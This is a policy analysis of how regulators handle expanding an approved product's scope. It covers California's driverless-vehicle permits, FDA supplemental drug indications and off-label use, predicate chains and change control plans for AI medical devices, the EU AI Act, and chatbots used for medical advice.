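The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, after a year of consultation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country. The rules also allow driverless trucks, which California had banned. The DMV approved all the Waymo extensions in the table before it adopted the rules, so the company grew to its present area without having to meet the new thresholds.

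Light vehicles need 50,000 test miles in each testing phase, and heavy vehicles need 500,000. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour need 10,000. In each phase, a truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in other states if it supplies the same reports.

At the US road death rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.0005 deaths in a 50,000-mile test, or one death in about 2,000 such tests. By the rule of three, a test without a death shows only that the car's death rate is probably below 6,000 per 100 million miles, nearly 6,000 times the human rate. Even in the 500,000-mile test for trucks, the expected number of deaths at the human rate would be only about 0.005.

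The test is also weak at detecting injury risk. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, an average of about a third of a crash in 50,000 miles. A car three times as dangerous would average about one injury crash over that distance, but would have a 37% chance of having none.

But 50,000 miles is enough to reveal frequent faults. If a car never stalls in traffic during the test, its true rate of stalling is probably below once in 17,000 miles. The threshold is therefore useful for screening out companies whose cars cannot yet cope with ordinary streets before they remove the driver. It cannot establish that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock showed that no company could drive far enough before launch to establish that, so a higher threshold would not have solved the problem. California will be the only state with a fixed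 test mileage, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*.

A more serious weakness is that, although a company must drive the required miles and report what happened, no number of collisions or system failures automatically leads to refusal. The mileage is an expansion criterion that measures effort, while the DMV judges results under the test of "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington points out that the rules do not define that phrase, which leaves the DMV wide discretion.

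Extending an existing deployment permit takes 25,000 test miles instead of 50,000. A lower requirement makes sense, since much of a company's record carries over to a similar place. But the requirement is the same whether the company is adding one suburb, half the state, or freeways for the first time. The company may also drive all 25,000 miles with a human at the wheel, so it could start driverless service in a new area without having driven any driverless miles there. Waymo's fleet covers 25,000 miles in about an hour, so the minimum hardly constrains a large operator.

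California DMV lists seven changes that require an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, for instance on weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The list of changes that require a permit amendment does not include a larger fleet, fewer remote staff per car, or a software update. A company with permission for a city may go from 100 cars to 1,000 without amending its permit, although ten times as many cars will meet ten times as many school buses and fire engines. The amendment rules cover task and place well, but mostly leave volume and human supervision to the company.

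For years NHTSA has invited companies to publish voluntary safety self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. Covington describes most of them as high-level accounts of the product. In California, a company must now describe its safety case to get a permit. The description must address 14 subjects, including cybersecurity, maintenance and how the company investigates incidents.

The description could provide an engineering argument that a record from one city holds in another, which mileage cannot provide. It also has to cover remote assistance, including what the remote worker can see, how long the signal takes and how the company trains its staff. These are the right details to require after the remote worker's mistake over a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

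How much the safety case adds depends on who reads it. The company writes it and chooses which technical standards to follow. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wants a description of how the evidence supports the argument, not all the evidence itself, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". It may bring in outside experts but does not have to. It dropped a proposal that companies submit a revised version within ten business days of any material change, after commenters called the duty unclear and burdensome. The DMV can ask for an update at any time, but otherwise it sees the argument only when the company files an application. A well-written safety case with a gap could pass such a review, particularly as the rules do not require the company to publish it for others to criticise.

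California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time the car stopped driving itself, even if the test driver had taken over as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. They could also make a careful company look worse than a reckless one. Test reports now cover only takeovers that respond to a system failure. This measure is more relevant but also more subjective, because the company has to judge which takeovers qualify.

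Companies must also report miles driven, collisions, hard braking and immobilisations. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane from which the driverless car cannot continue, so someone has to drive or retrieve it. These reports give San Francisco part of the street obstruction data it asked for in 2023, but a car that blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives off does not count as an immobilisation.

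Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the case as urgent. The notices record some violations that are missing from crash data, but only those an officer sees.

The final text dropped a requirement that San Francisco wanted to keep. An earlier draft required a light or other signal on the outside of the car to show emergency crews whether it was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The DMV removed this requirement, saying that vehicle equipment is a federal matter and that state law requires only an indicator inside the cabin. SFMTA replied that the law did not require the deletion and that removing the signal would make emergency work more dangerous.

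**Graduated enforcement.** Where a full suspension would be excessive, the rules let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a human back in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company gets a restriction lifted by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem. Companies don't need the DMV's approval for the size of their fleets, and the power to shrink them partly makes up for that. But the DMV can use this power only after it notices a problem, when the larger fleet is already on the road.

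### Texas and Britain

Texas has far fewer steps. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars without a special state permit if the cars had insurance and a recording device and could obey traffic law. It also barred cities from making their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, added a state authorisation for commercial driverless services, which took effect in 2026. A company certifies its own compliance with the conditions, such as that a car will stop safely if its system fails, and files a plan for emergency services. Texas requires no test mileage or separate testing stage, and an authorised company can move into another Texas city without amending its authorisation. The state can restrict or withdraw the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

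This gets a useful product to people sooner and lets evidence from real traffic build up faster. Sidley notes that driverless trucking advanced significantly in Texas while California still banned it. The drawback is that the company doesn't have to persuade anyone outside it before each extension. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times, and Waymo refused. California's additional steps would have let the DMV examine Waymo's safety argument for Austin before service began, though the district would still have had no veto.

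Britain is building a national scheme under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver and clearer than California's "unreasonable risk", although it still has to be put into numbers. The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it said it would bring forward the part on passenger services to spring 2026, so that companies could begin small pilots of driverless taxis and buses before the full system for authorising vehicles exists.

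A British passenger permit differs from a Californian one in two ways that affect how its scope grows. First, a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so the authority for the affected area can refuse an extension. California rejected this kind of local veto, and the British version carries the same risk of a patchwork. Second, the permit lasts at most five years, so a company that wants to continue must apply again, and the authorities can then review its performance even if it is not asking to expand.

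## How approved drugs gain new uses

A US drug company that wants to sell its product for another disease normally has to produce new evidence about that disease, whereas California let Waymo extend its taxi service largely on the strength of its earlier record. If the FDA accepts the evidence, it adds a supplemental indication to the label, the official text on what the drug is for and how to use it. *Unintended Consequences of the Inflation Reduction Act* reports that about a third of drugs gain at least one further use after their first approval. In 2014 the FDA approved 40 supplemental indications and 44 new drugs, according to *Characteristics of Clinical Studies Used for US Food and Drug Administration Supplemental Indication Approvals* (Dhodapkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

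### What the firm has to prove

To add a use to an approved drug, the firm files a supplement to its original application. Under the federal rule *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application*, the supplement needs only the information that supports the change, so the firm can rely on what it has already shown about how it makes the drug and how toxic the drug is in animals. *A Regulatory Roadmap for Repurposing* adds that the firm may need fewer early studies because other patients have already taken the drug. FDA's *Report of Summary Level Review Under Section 3031 of 21st Century Cures* explains that for some supplements the agency may work from summaries of the trial data, provided that existing data show the drug is safe.

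The firm must separately show that the drug works in the new use. Since 1962 the law has required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which usually compare patients on the drug with similar patients on a placebo or another treatment. The FDA long took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) explains that a single trial may have a hidden bias, or its result may depend on the habits of one hospital. At the usual statistical threshold, one in forty trials of a useless drug will also appear to succeed by chance.

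The same guidance let a firm rely on one trial in the new use if trials in a related use supported its findings. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that would replace it, keeps this approach. FDA would consider how similar the two diseases are, whether the drug acts on them in the same way and whether the trials measured similar outcomes. For example, a drug approved for a cancer that has resisted other treatment might need only one more trial to be approved as a first treatment for the same cancer.

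Relying on one trial makes sense when there is already good reason to expect success. Suppose only 10% of proposed new uses work, and trials pass 90% of the uses that work and 2.5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 proposals, 90 effective uses and about 22 ineffective ones would pass, so a fifth of the approved uses would be ineffective. If half the proposals worked, 450 effective uses and about 12 ineffective ones would pass, and the ineffective share would fall below 3%. For the same reason, the draft warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug with poor prospects.

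Some extensions need no new trial of effectiveness. The FDA may extend an adult use to children if the disease and the response to the drug are similar enough in both groups, as it did with ibuprofen for pain. But children, or people who take a drug for longer, can face different risks, so the FDA can require a bigger or longer trial on safety grounds alone.

In February 2026, two senior FDA officials declared that a single pivotal trial would be the new default for approval (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). The FDA's June draft guidance includes that policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial. The change matters more for new drugs than for new uses of approved drugs, because one trial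 was already normal for new uses.

### Pembrolizumab, from melanoma to breast cancer

Merck's drug pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, helps the immune system attack tumours. The FDA first approved it in 2014 for advanced melanoma, and by April 2021 it had approved 19 more uses, by Dhodapkar and colleagues' count. The table gives six of the steps, with figures from the FDA's approval notices.

| Date | Use | Main evidence |
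|---|---|---|
| Sept 2014 | Advanced melanoma, after other drugs had failed | 173 patients, all given the drug; tumours shrank in about 24% of those on the approved dose |
| Oct 2015 | Advanced lung cancer with a certain marker, after chemotherapy | 61 patients, all given the drug; tumours shrank in 41% |
| Dec 2015 | Advanced melanoma, as first treatment | 834 patients in a randomised trial; they lived longer than on an older immune drug |
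| Oct 2016 | Advanced lung cancer with high levels of the marker, as first treatment | 305 patients in a randomised trial; the death rate was 40% lower than on chemotherapy |
| May 2017 | Any advanced solid tumour with a certain DNA-repair defect, after other treatment | 149 patients in five trials, all given the drug; tumours shrank in 39.6% |
| July 2021 | An aggressive type of early breast cancer, before and after surgery | 1,174 patients in a randomised trial; the cancer progressed or returned, or the patient died, in 16%, against 24% on chemotherapy with a placebo |

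The FDA gave accelerated approval to the three uses tested without a comparison group, which were for patients with few other options. It can grant this approval on an early sign such as tumour shrinkage, while the firm goes on to confirm the benefit. When Merck wanted approval to treat people earlier in their illness, it had to show that they did better on its drug than on the existing treatment.

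The FDA held to this with the breast cancer application. Merck first applied with early results showing that tumours disappeared before surgery somewhat more often with pembrolizumab. But surgery and chemotherapy cure many of these patients, and the drug can permanently damage the glands that make hormones. In February 2021 the FDA's outside advisers voted 10 to 0 to wait for more data. The FDA turned the application down, then approved it that July after longer follow-up showed fewer relapses.

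A drug that works against some cancers can still fail against another. By 2017 pembrolizumab was approved for several cancers, including Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. That year the FDA halted trials that combined it with standard drugs for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, because more patients had died with it than without it. If the FDA had accepted the drug's earlier record in place of a trial, doctors might have given the combination to thousands of myeloma patients before anyone noticed the extra deaths.

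The FDA's rules for approving new uses of a drug are stricter than California's rules for driverless taxis, which set a minimum test mileage but no limit on collisions. A drug company usually has to name its main measure of success before the trial starts and compare its patients with others who did not get the drug, so a failed trial is hard to explain away. But once the FDA approves a use, it normally doesn't limit how many patients can get the drug, so a harm too rare to appear among a few hundred people in a trial may first show up in ordinary practice.

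### How later uses compare with first ones

Vokinger and colleagues (2023) examined drugs that gained more than one use in the United States or Europe between 2011 and 2020. They used ratings from the French and German bodies that assess how much a drug adds to existing treatment (BMJ Group, *Patients need better treatments, not just more of the same, says expert*). In the US sample of 124 first uses and 335 later ones, 41% of the rated first uses (44 of 107) had high therapeutic value, compared with 34% of the rated later uses (61 of 179). In Europe, the figures were 47% and 36%.

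Those raw gaps could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the comparison covers only each drug's first three US uses and adjusts for other differences. In that comparison, the second use was 36% less likely than the first to be rated highly, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 57%. The third was 45% less likely, though its interval just includes no difference. Only 53% of later US uses had a rating, compared with 86% of first uses, and the missing ratings could change the result.

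A low rating also doesn't mean the drug is ineffective. The FDA asks whether a drug works and whether its benefits exceed its risks, but generally doesn't require it to beat existing treatments. Firms may start with the disease in which their drug does the most good. By the time they reach the third disease, competing drugs may have raised the standard that the French and German assessors use.

Dhodapkar and colleagues examined the trials behind 146 uses that the FDA added to 107 drugs from 2017 to 2019. Only 15.8% of the added uses had two or more main trials, compared with 44% of the same drugs' original uses. The trials were otherwise similar. About three quarters of the uses in each group had at least one randomised trial, and about 60% had a double-blind one, in which neither patients nor doctors know who gets the drug.

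Later uses were more likely than original uses to have a trial lasting at least a year (55% against 28%). Part of that difference probably comes from cancer, which made up more of the later uses and has much longer trials. Cancer trials were weaker in other ways. Among trials with a comparison group, 51% of those in cancer were double-blind, against 92% in other fields. Only 28% of all cancer trials used a clinical outcome such as survival as their main measure, against 61% of trials in other fields.

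Comparing later approvals with a drug's original approval can also mislead, because the standard for new drugs has changed. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) found that the share of approvals with at least two main trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017. A drug first approved under the older practice would look better supported in its original use than in later ones, even if the FDA treated applications for new drugs and new uses alike in any given year.

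Outsiders have less information for checking a drug's later uses than its original ones. *Real-World Evidence in FDA Approvals for Labeling Expansion of Small Molecules* reports that the FDA publishes its staff's reviews of original applications, but only the approval letter and label for supplements. The researchers therefore had to search trial registries and journals to work out which studies of ordinary medical records firms had probably submitted between 2022 and 2024.

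### Why a firm may start with a small use

US law rewards firms that develop drugs for rare diseases, called orphan drugs. A disease generally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. The firm gets help with its research costs, lower fees and seven years in which the FDA will not approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease. It may also be able to charge a high price, because patients have few alternatives. Since a drug normally has one list price for all its uses, a firm could set a high price while the drug treats a small group who benefit greatly, then keep that price when the drug is used for a larger group.

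*Initial and supplementary indication approval of new targeted cancer drugs* (Michaeli, Mills and colleagues, 2022) tested whether approvals follow this order. It covered 357 approvals in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia, for 25 cancer drugs with 100 uses between them. Of the approvals for first uses, 43.8% had orphan status, compared with 22.2% of those for later uses. Approvals for first uses also relied more often on early-stage trials (40.6% against 23.4%). First uses scored highly for clinical benefit more often, though this difference could be due to chance.

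A firm seeking a high price would choose this order, but it would often arise for medical reasons anyway. Doctors can more easily justify trying an unproven cancer drug on people whose other treatments have failed, and regulators give priority to serious diseases that lack a good treatment. Michaeli and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. Researchers might be able to do so by examining the firms' internal plans or comparing similar drugs under different pricing rules.

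Most orphan drugs have not been approved for common diseases. *Orphan drug label expansions* (Wonder, 2024) reports a study by Miller and Lanthier of 491 orphan drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2022. About 65% were still approved for just one rare disease, 15% for several rare diseases, and 20% for both rare and common diseases. The 20% share will probably rise, because the newest drugs had had little time to gain new uses.

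The minority of orphan drugs that do gain further uses can earn a great deal. Citeline's *Orphan Drug Spending* describes a study by Chua and colleagues of 15 top-selling drugs with both rare and common uses, in which only a fifth of the spending was for the rare ones. But some such drugs start with a common disease and add a rare one later, so high spending on common uses is weak evidence that firms planned to start with a rare disease. Chua told AJMC, in *Spending on Orphan Drugs for Common Diseases Not Rare at All*, that it was good to reuse drugs "with established safety records" for rare diseases, but questioned whether their makers should get the full orphan benefits.

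Incentives can also keep a drug's label narrow. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, negotiate some drug prices. The act originally exempted an orphan drug only if it was for a single rare disease. Patient groups warned that firms would stop seeking approval for further rare diseases and leave doctors to prescribe the drugs for unapproved uses, according to Citeline's *IRA’s Orphan Drug Exemption Could Lead to More Off-Label Prescribing*. Congress extended the exemption in 2025 to drugs for several rare diseases, but a drug still loses it if the firm adds a common disease to the label.

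### Prescribing beyond the label

Once a drug is on the US market, doctors may prescribe it for uses that the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label use. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) studied 160 widely used drugs and estimated that 21% of their use in doctors' offices in 2001 was off-label. About 73% of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. Children in hospital often need drugs that firms have tested only in adults, and Dhodapkar and colleagues estimated that 80% of children's hospital stays involved off-label drugs.

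Off-label use can be good medicine, especially when a disease is too rare for a large trial, but the danger depends on how strong the evidence is. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed about 46,000 adults in Quebec and found that side effects serious enough to stop treatment were 54% more frequent for off-label uses without strong evidence than for approved uses. Off-label uses with strong evidence showed no clear difference from approved ones. The study was observational, but it supports the FDA's practice of asking for evidence for each use.

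Firms may not promote a drug's unapproved uses as freely as doctors may prescribe it for them. Gabapentin, for example, was approved as an epilepsy drug when its maker, Warner-Lambert, marketed it for bipolar disorder and several kinds of pain. In 2004 the company pleaded guilty, and it and its parent, Pfizer, agreed to pay $430 million.

Off-label sales reduce a firm's incentive to seek approval for a new use. Let *q* be the chance that a trial succeeds, *R* the extra revenue from approval, *C* the cost of the trial and *L* the existing sales lost if it fails. The trial is worth running only if *qR* is greater than *C* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Suppose the new use could bring in $500 million, the trial costs $100 million and the chance of success is 60%. With no off-label sales, the firm expects $300 million in revenue from a $100 million trial. If doctors already prescribe $350 million worth of the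 drug for that use, approval adds only $150 million, and a failed trial could end the existing sales. The firm then expects $90 million in extra revenue against $240 million in trial costs and lost sales, so it is better off not running the trial.

Only the company that holds a drug's approval may file a supplement to it, so a university that proves a new use for an old drug cannot add that use to the label. Once cheap copies are available, the company has little to gain from adding it.

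Firms still study many new uses. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* examined 600 trials that companies began after a group of new drugs was approved, and found that 363 (60.5%) concerned diseases outside the first label. One reason to seek approval for a new use is that insurers may demand extra paperwork before they pay for an off-label prescription. That cannot be the only reason, because cancer accounted for 53% of the added uses that Dhodapkar and colleagues counted, even though Medicare covers off-label cancer treatments that appear in certain reference works.

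Firms also seek approval for a new use so that they can advertise it, but they can now promote unapproved uses more freely than before. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug off-label, holding that the government could not punish truthful speech about a lawful use. In January 2025 the FDA issued guidance on how firms may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. Doctors benefit from seeing good studies sooner. But the FDA cannot order a firm to seek approval for a new use, and the more freely the firm can market a drug for that use without approval, the less reason it has to run the trial.

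## When a changed AI product needs new approval

The maker of an AI product can change it, sometimes every few weeks, whereas a drug stays chemically the same while its uses grow. Regulators therefore have to decide which changes to an AI product need a new review. For most medical devices in the United States, the FDA decides by comparing the new or altered device with one already on the market.

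### Clearance by comparison

To count as substantially equivalent and get 510(k) clearance, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If it works differently, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the maker's choice of predicate also determines the new device's classification, the special rules it must follow and the evidence the FDA will expect.

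Much depends on how broadly the FDA reads "the same intended use". *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 programs that help doctors read medical scans. One chain began with OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to find bone fractures. It became the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, and Transpara became a predicate for other breast cancer programs. On another branch, a fracture detector called BoneView became the predicate for a program that detects collapsed lungs.

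Youssef and colleagues found these mismatches only among the 25 programs that help with diagnosis, not among the other 73, which sort urgent scans or mark suspicious spots. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* likewise describes mostly small differences between 24 intensive-care devices and their predicates, but it names three whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

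A predicate chain can also reduce human supervision. *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization* found that a prescription-only rehabilitation system had served as the predicate for an over-the-counter knee wrap.

Makers also submit tests of their own devices, so the FDA did not necessarily accept fracture results as proof that a program could find cancer. But when the tasks differ this much, the comparison provides little assurance, and most of it has to come from those tests. Outsiders can rarely judge them. For 56 of the 98 programs, the public summary did not explain how the maker had established the correct answers, and only 13 programs had a peer-reviewed publication.

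Small differences can also add up. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers, and the FDA accepts a new program as equivalent if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If each new program is two points worse than its predicate, the fifth will detect only 80%. The FDA would have accepted all five, even though the fifth would not qualify as equivalent to the original.

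In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) call this kind of cumulative change predicate creep. They traced one model of the da Vinci surgical robot back through 50 devices in 15 product categories, including simple hand-held instruments. They also describe a metal hip implant that combined three features, each from a different predicate. The maker sold it without a clinical trial of the combination, then had to recall it because it shed metal particles.

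AI devices have changed quickly under this system. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, studied devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. For 2024, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 50 of 141 predicates (35%) were not AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market only 2.2 years, so a chain can go through four or five generations in a decade.

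### What recalls show

A flaw in a predicate may recur in the devices that makers compare with it. Medtech Insight's *Recall Chances Higher For 510(k) Devices With Recalled Predicates, Studies Show* reports that two studies in the medical journal JAMA found more recalls among devices whose predicates had been recalled. In one of them, by Kadakia and colleagues, such devices had about six times the risk of the most serious class of recall. Part of that gap may arise because some types of device are riskier than others, and makers choose predicates of the same type as their own device.

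Recall rates are also hard to compare across approval routes because each route handles different kinds of device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. This doesn't show that stricter review makes a device less safe, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices, such as many implants.

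MedTech Dive described a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI devices and found that those lacking information on supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This information is often missing. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices to a registered prospective trial.

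These findings support asking for more clinical evidence, but they don't show that long predicate chains cause harm. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. Recalls are also a poor measure of slow decline. As *AEGIS* points out, if a program gets worse as a hospital's scanners or patients change, there may be no single event that prompts a report to the FDA.

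### The predetermined change control plan

The maker of a cleared device normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages makers from improving AI software, and most leave it unchanged after authorisation. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again.

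FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. The December 2024 version describes the plan's three parts in detail.

1. **The description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether software or people will make them, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining the AI on new data, accepting images from more kinds of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup of the patients whom the device already covers.
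2. **The modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the AI, test it and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the result and abandon the change.
3. **The impact assessment** sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

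A change falls outside the plan if it is not on the list, or if the maker departs from the protocol, for example by using a different method to establish the correct diagnosis. The maker will then probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one can be illegal. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Differences in sources may explain some of this gap, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices do not always agree.

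*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* has the most recent count, which runs to April 2026. It reports plans for 34 of 870 radiology AI devices (3.9%). Use is growing, as the FDA cleared 22 of those 34 devices in 2025. The paper also reports 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, but that total appears to include devices without AI.

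### A plan worked through

Makers can keep commercially sensitive parts of a plan confidential, and the public summaries often give little detail. The hypothetical examples in the FDA's guidance show more clearly how a plan works. In one, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

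The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan lets that rate fall by at most two percentage points. The maker collects new data, retrains the software and tests it on patients who were not in the training data. To pass, the software must produce significantly fewer false alarms than the original, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must stay above 88%.

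If the maker tests the new version on 100 emergencies and it detects 90, the interval is about 82% to 95%. The software fails, even though its measured detection rate has not changed, because the test was too small to rule out a serious decline. If it detects 1,350 of 1,500, the interval is about 88.4% to 91.4% and the software passes. The maker can then release the update, revise the label and tell hospitals without waiting for the FDA.

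In this example, each update is compared with the original software, so five updates could not each lose another two points. The guidance recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. The law has a similar safeguard for other makers' devices. If a predicate has a plan, a new device must match the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

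Suppose the retrained software turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. The maker would need a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. Similarly, the FDA requires a new application if a program that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays learns to spot collapsed lungs, even if it is equally accurate at both tasks. The maker of a skin program for doctors would also have to apply again before offering it directly to patients.

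### How far a plan binds the FDA

By statute, an authorised plan commits the FDA in advance on the changes the plan lists. If the maker follows the plan, the FDA cannot require a new application for those changes merely because the agency has grown more cautious. This is a firmer promise than Utah makes to the firms in its pilots. In turn, the maker must abandon any update that fails the agreed test.

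However, the promise mostly covers improvements to the product, and seldom wider use. Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says it would struggle to judge most changes to the stated conditions or patients in advance, though it may allow a few, such as use with an additional piece of equipment. This caution is reasonable because a maker can set a pass mark for a known problem such as false alarms, but a new task may cause harms that nobody thought to measure.

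A plan can still widen a product's use within those limits. In another of the FDA's examples, the skin program works with one camera, and its plan lets the maker add smartphones that meet a set standard. Many more clinics could then use it without a new FDA decision or a cap on volume. Under the plan, the maker tests whether the program reads the new images equally well, but might not test whether busier or less experienced clinics use the results equally well.

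Enforcement is the weaker part of the commitment. The maker runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the records. The FDA can inspect those records, but it does not intend to review again whether changes are adequate if the maker followed the plan. Public summaries of radiology plans scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, and none specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. Hospitals therefore cannot easily check whether an update met the promised standard.

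### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem through a product's intended purpose, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A high-risk AI system needs a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. AI medical devices count as high-risk if device law already requires an outside body to assess them. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose.

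Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define the changes. The EU's medical device law also has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. For a maker subject to both laws, an update could therefore be acceptable under one but need a new assessment under the other.

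These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

The Act, as adopted, also required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2026. In a sandbox, a firm agrees a plan with the authority, develops or tests its system under supervision, and receives a report on what it did and learned. Assessors must take the report into account, which may speed up their work, but the report does not replace the conformity assessment. A firm that follows the plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines but remains liable for any damage it causes.

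Firms can test some high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, on real people outside a sandbox. They need the authority's approval and normally the participants' informed consent, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. For medical devices, the existing rules on clinical investigations apply instead. In both kinds of test, the firm collects evidence before it gets general permission to sell, so the Act's sandboxes are mainly a way into the market and do not commit anyone to widening a permission later.

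### Medical advice from general chatbots

All these rules assume that a maker states what its product is for. People ask general-purpose chatbots about symptoms, test results and medicines, although no regulator has approved the chatbots for that use. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Using a chatbot this way differs from off-label prescribing because the chatbot has no approved use to begin with, and often no doctor is involved.

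According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. In March, the FDA had given breakthrough status to an application for patients made by the company RecovryAI. That status gives a maker more help and faster review, but not permission to sell.

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A 2016 act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine is therefore excluded, while one that its maker sells for diagnosing sleep apnoea is a device. The act also excludes some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the reasons for its advice, but this exclusion doesn't cover chatbots for patients.

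In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions, generally in the industry's favour. A watch that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin, for example, can now count as a wellness product if its maker offers the reading only for wellness and meets certain other conditions. The watch must not claim to diagnose high blood pressure or tell the wearer to take a particular medical step. The FDA also became more willing to leave alone software that gives professionals a single recommendation when only one option makes medical sense.

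Whether a chatbot needs the FDA's authorisation depends on its maker's purpose, so two chatbots could give a patient the same answer and have a different legal status. A company that sells a chatbot for diagnosis needs authorisation, but a company that offers a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis has a good argument that it does not. The second company can also replace the underlying model without running any of the tests in a change control plan, even if the new model gives different medical advice.

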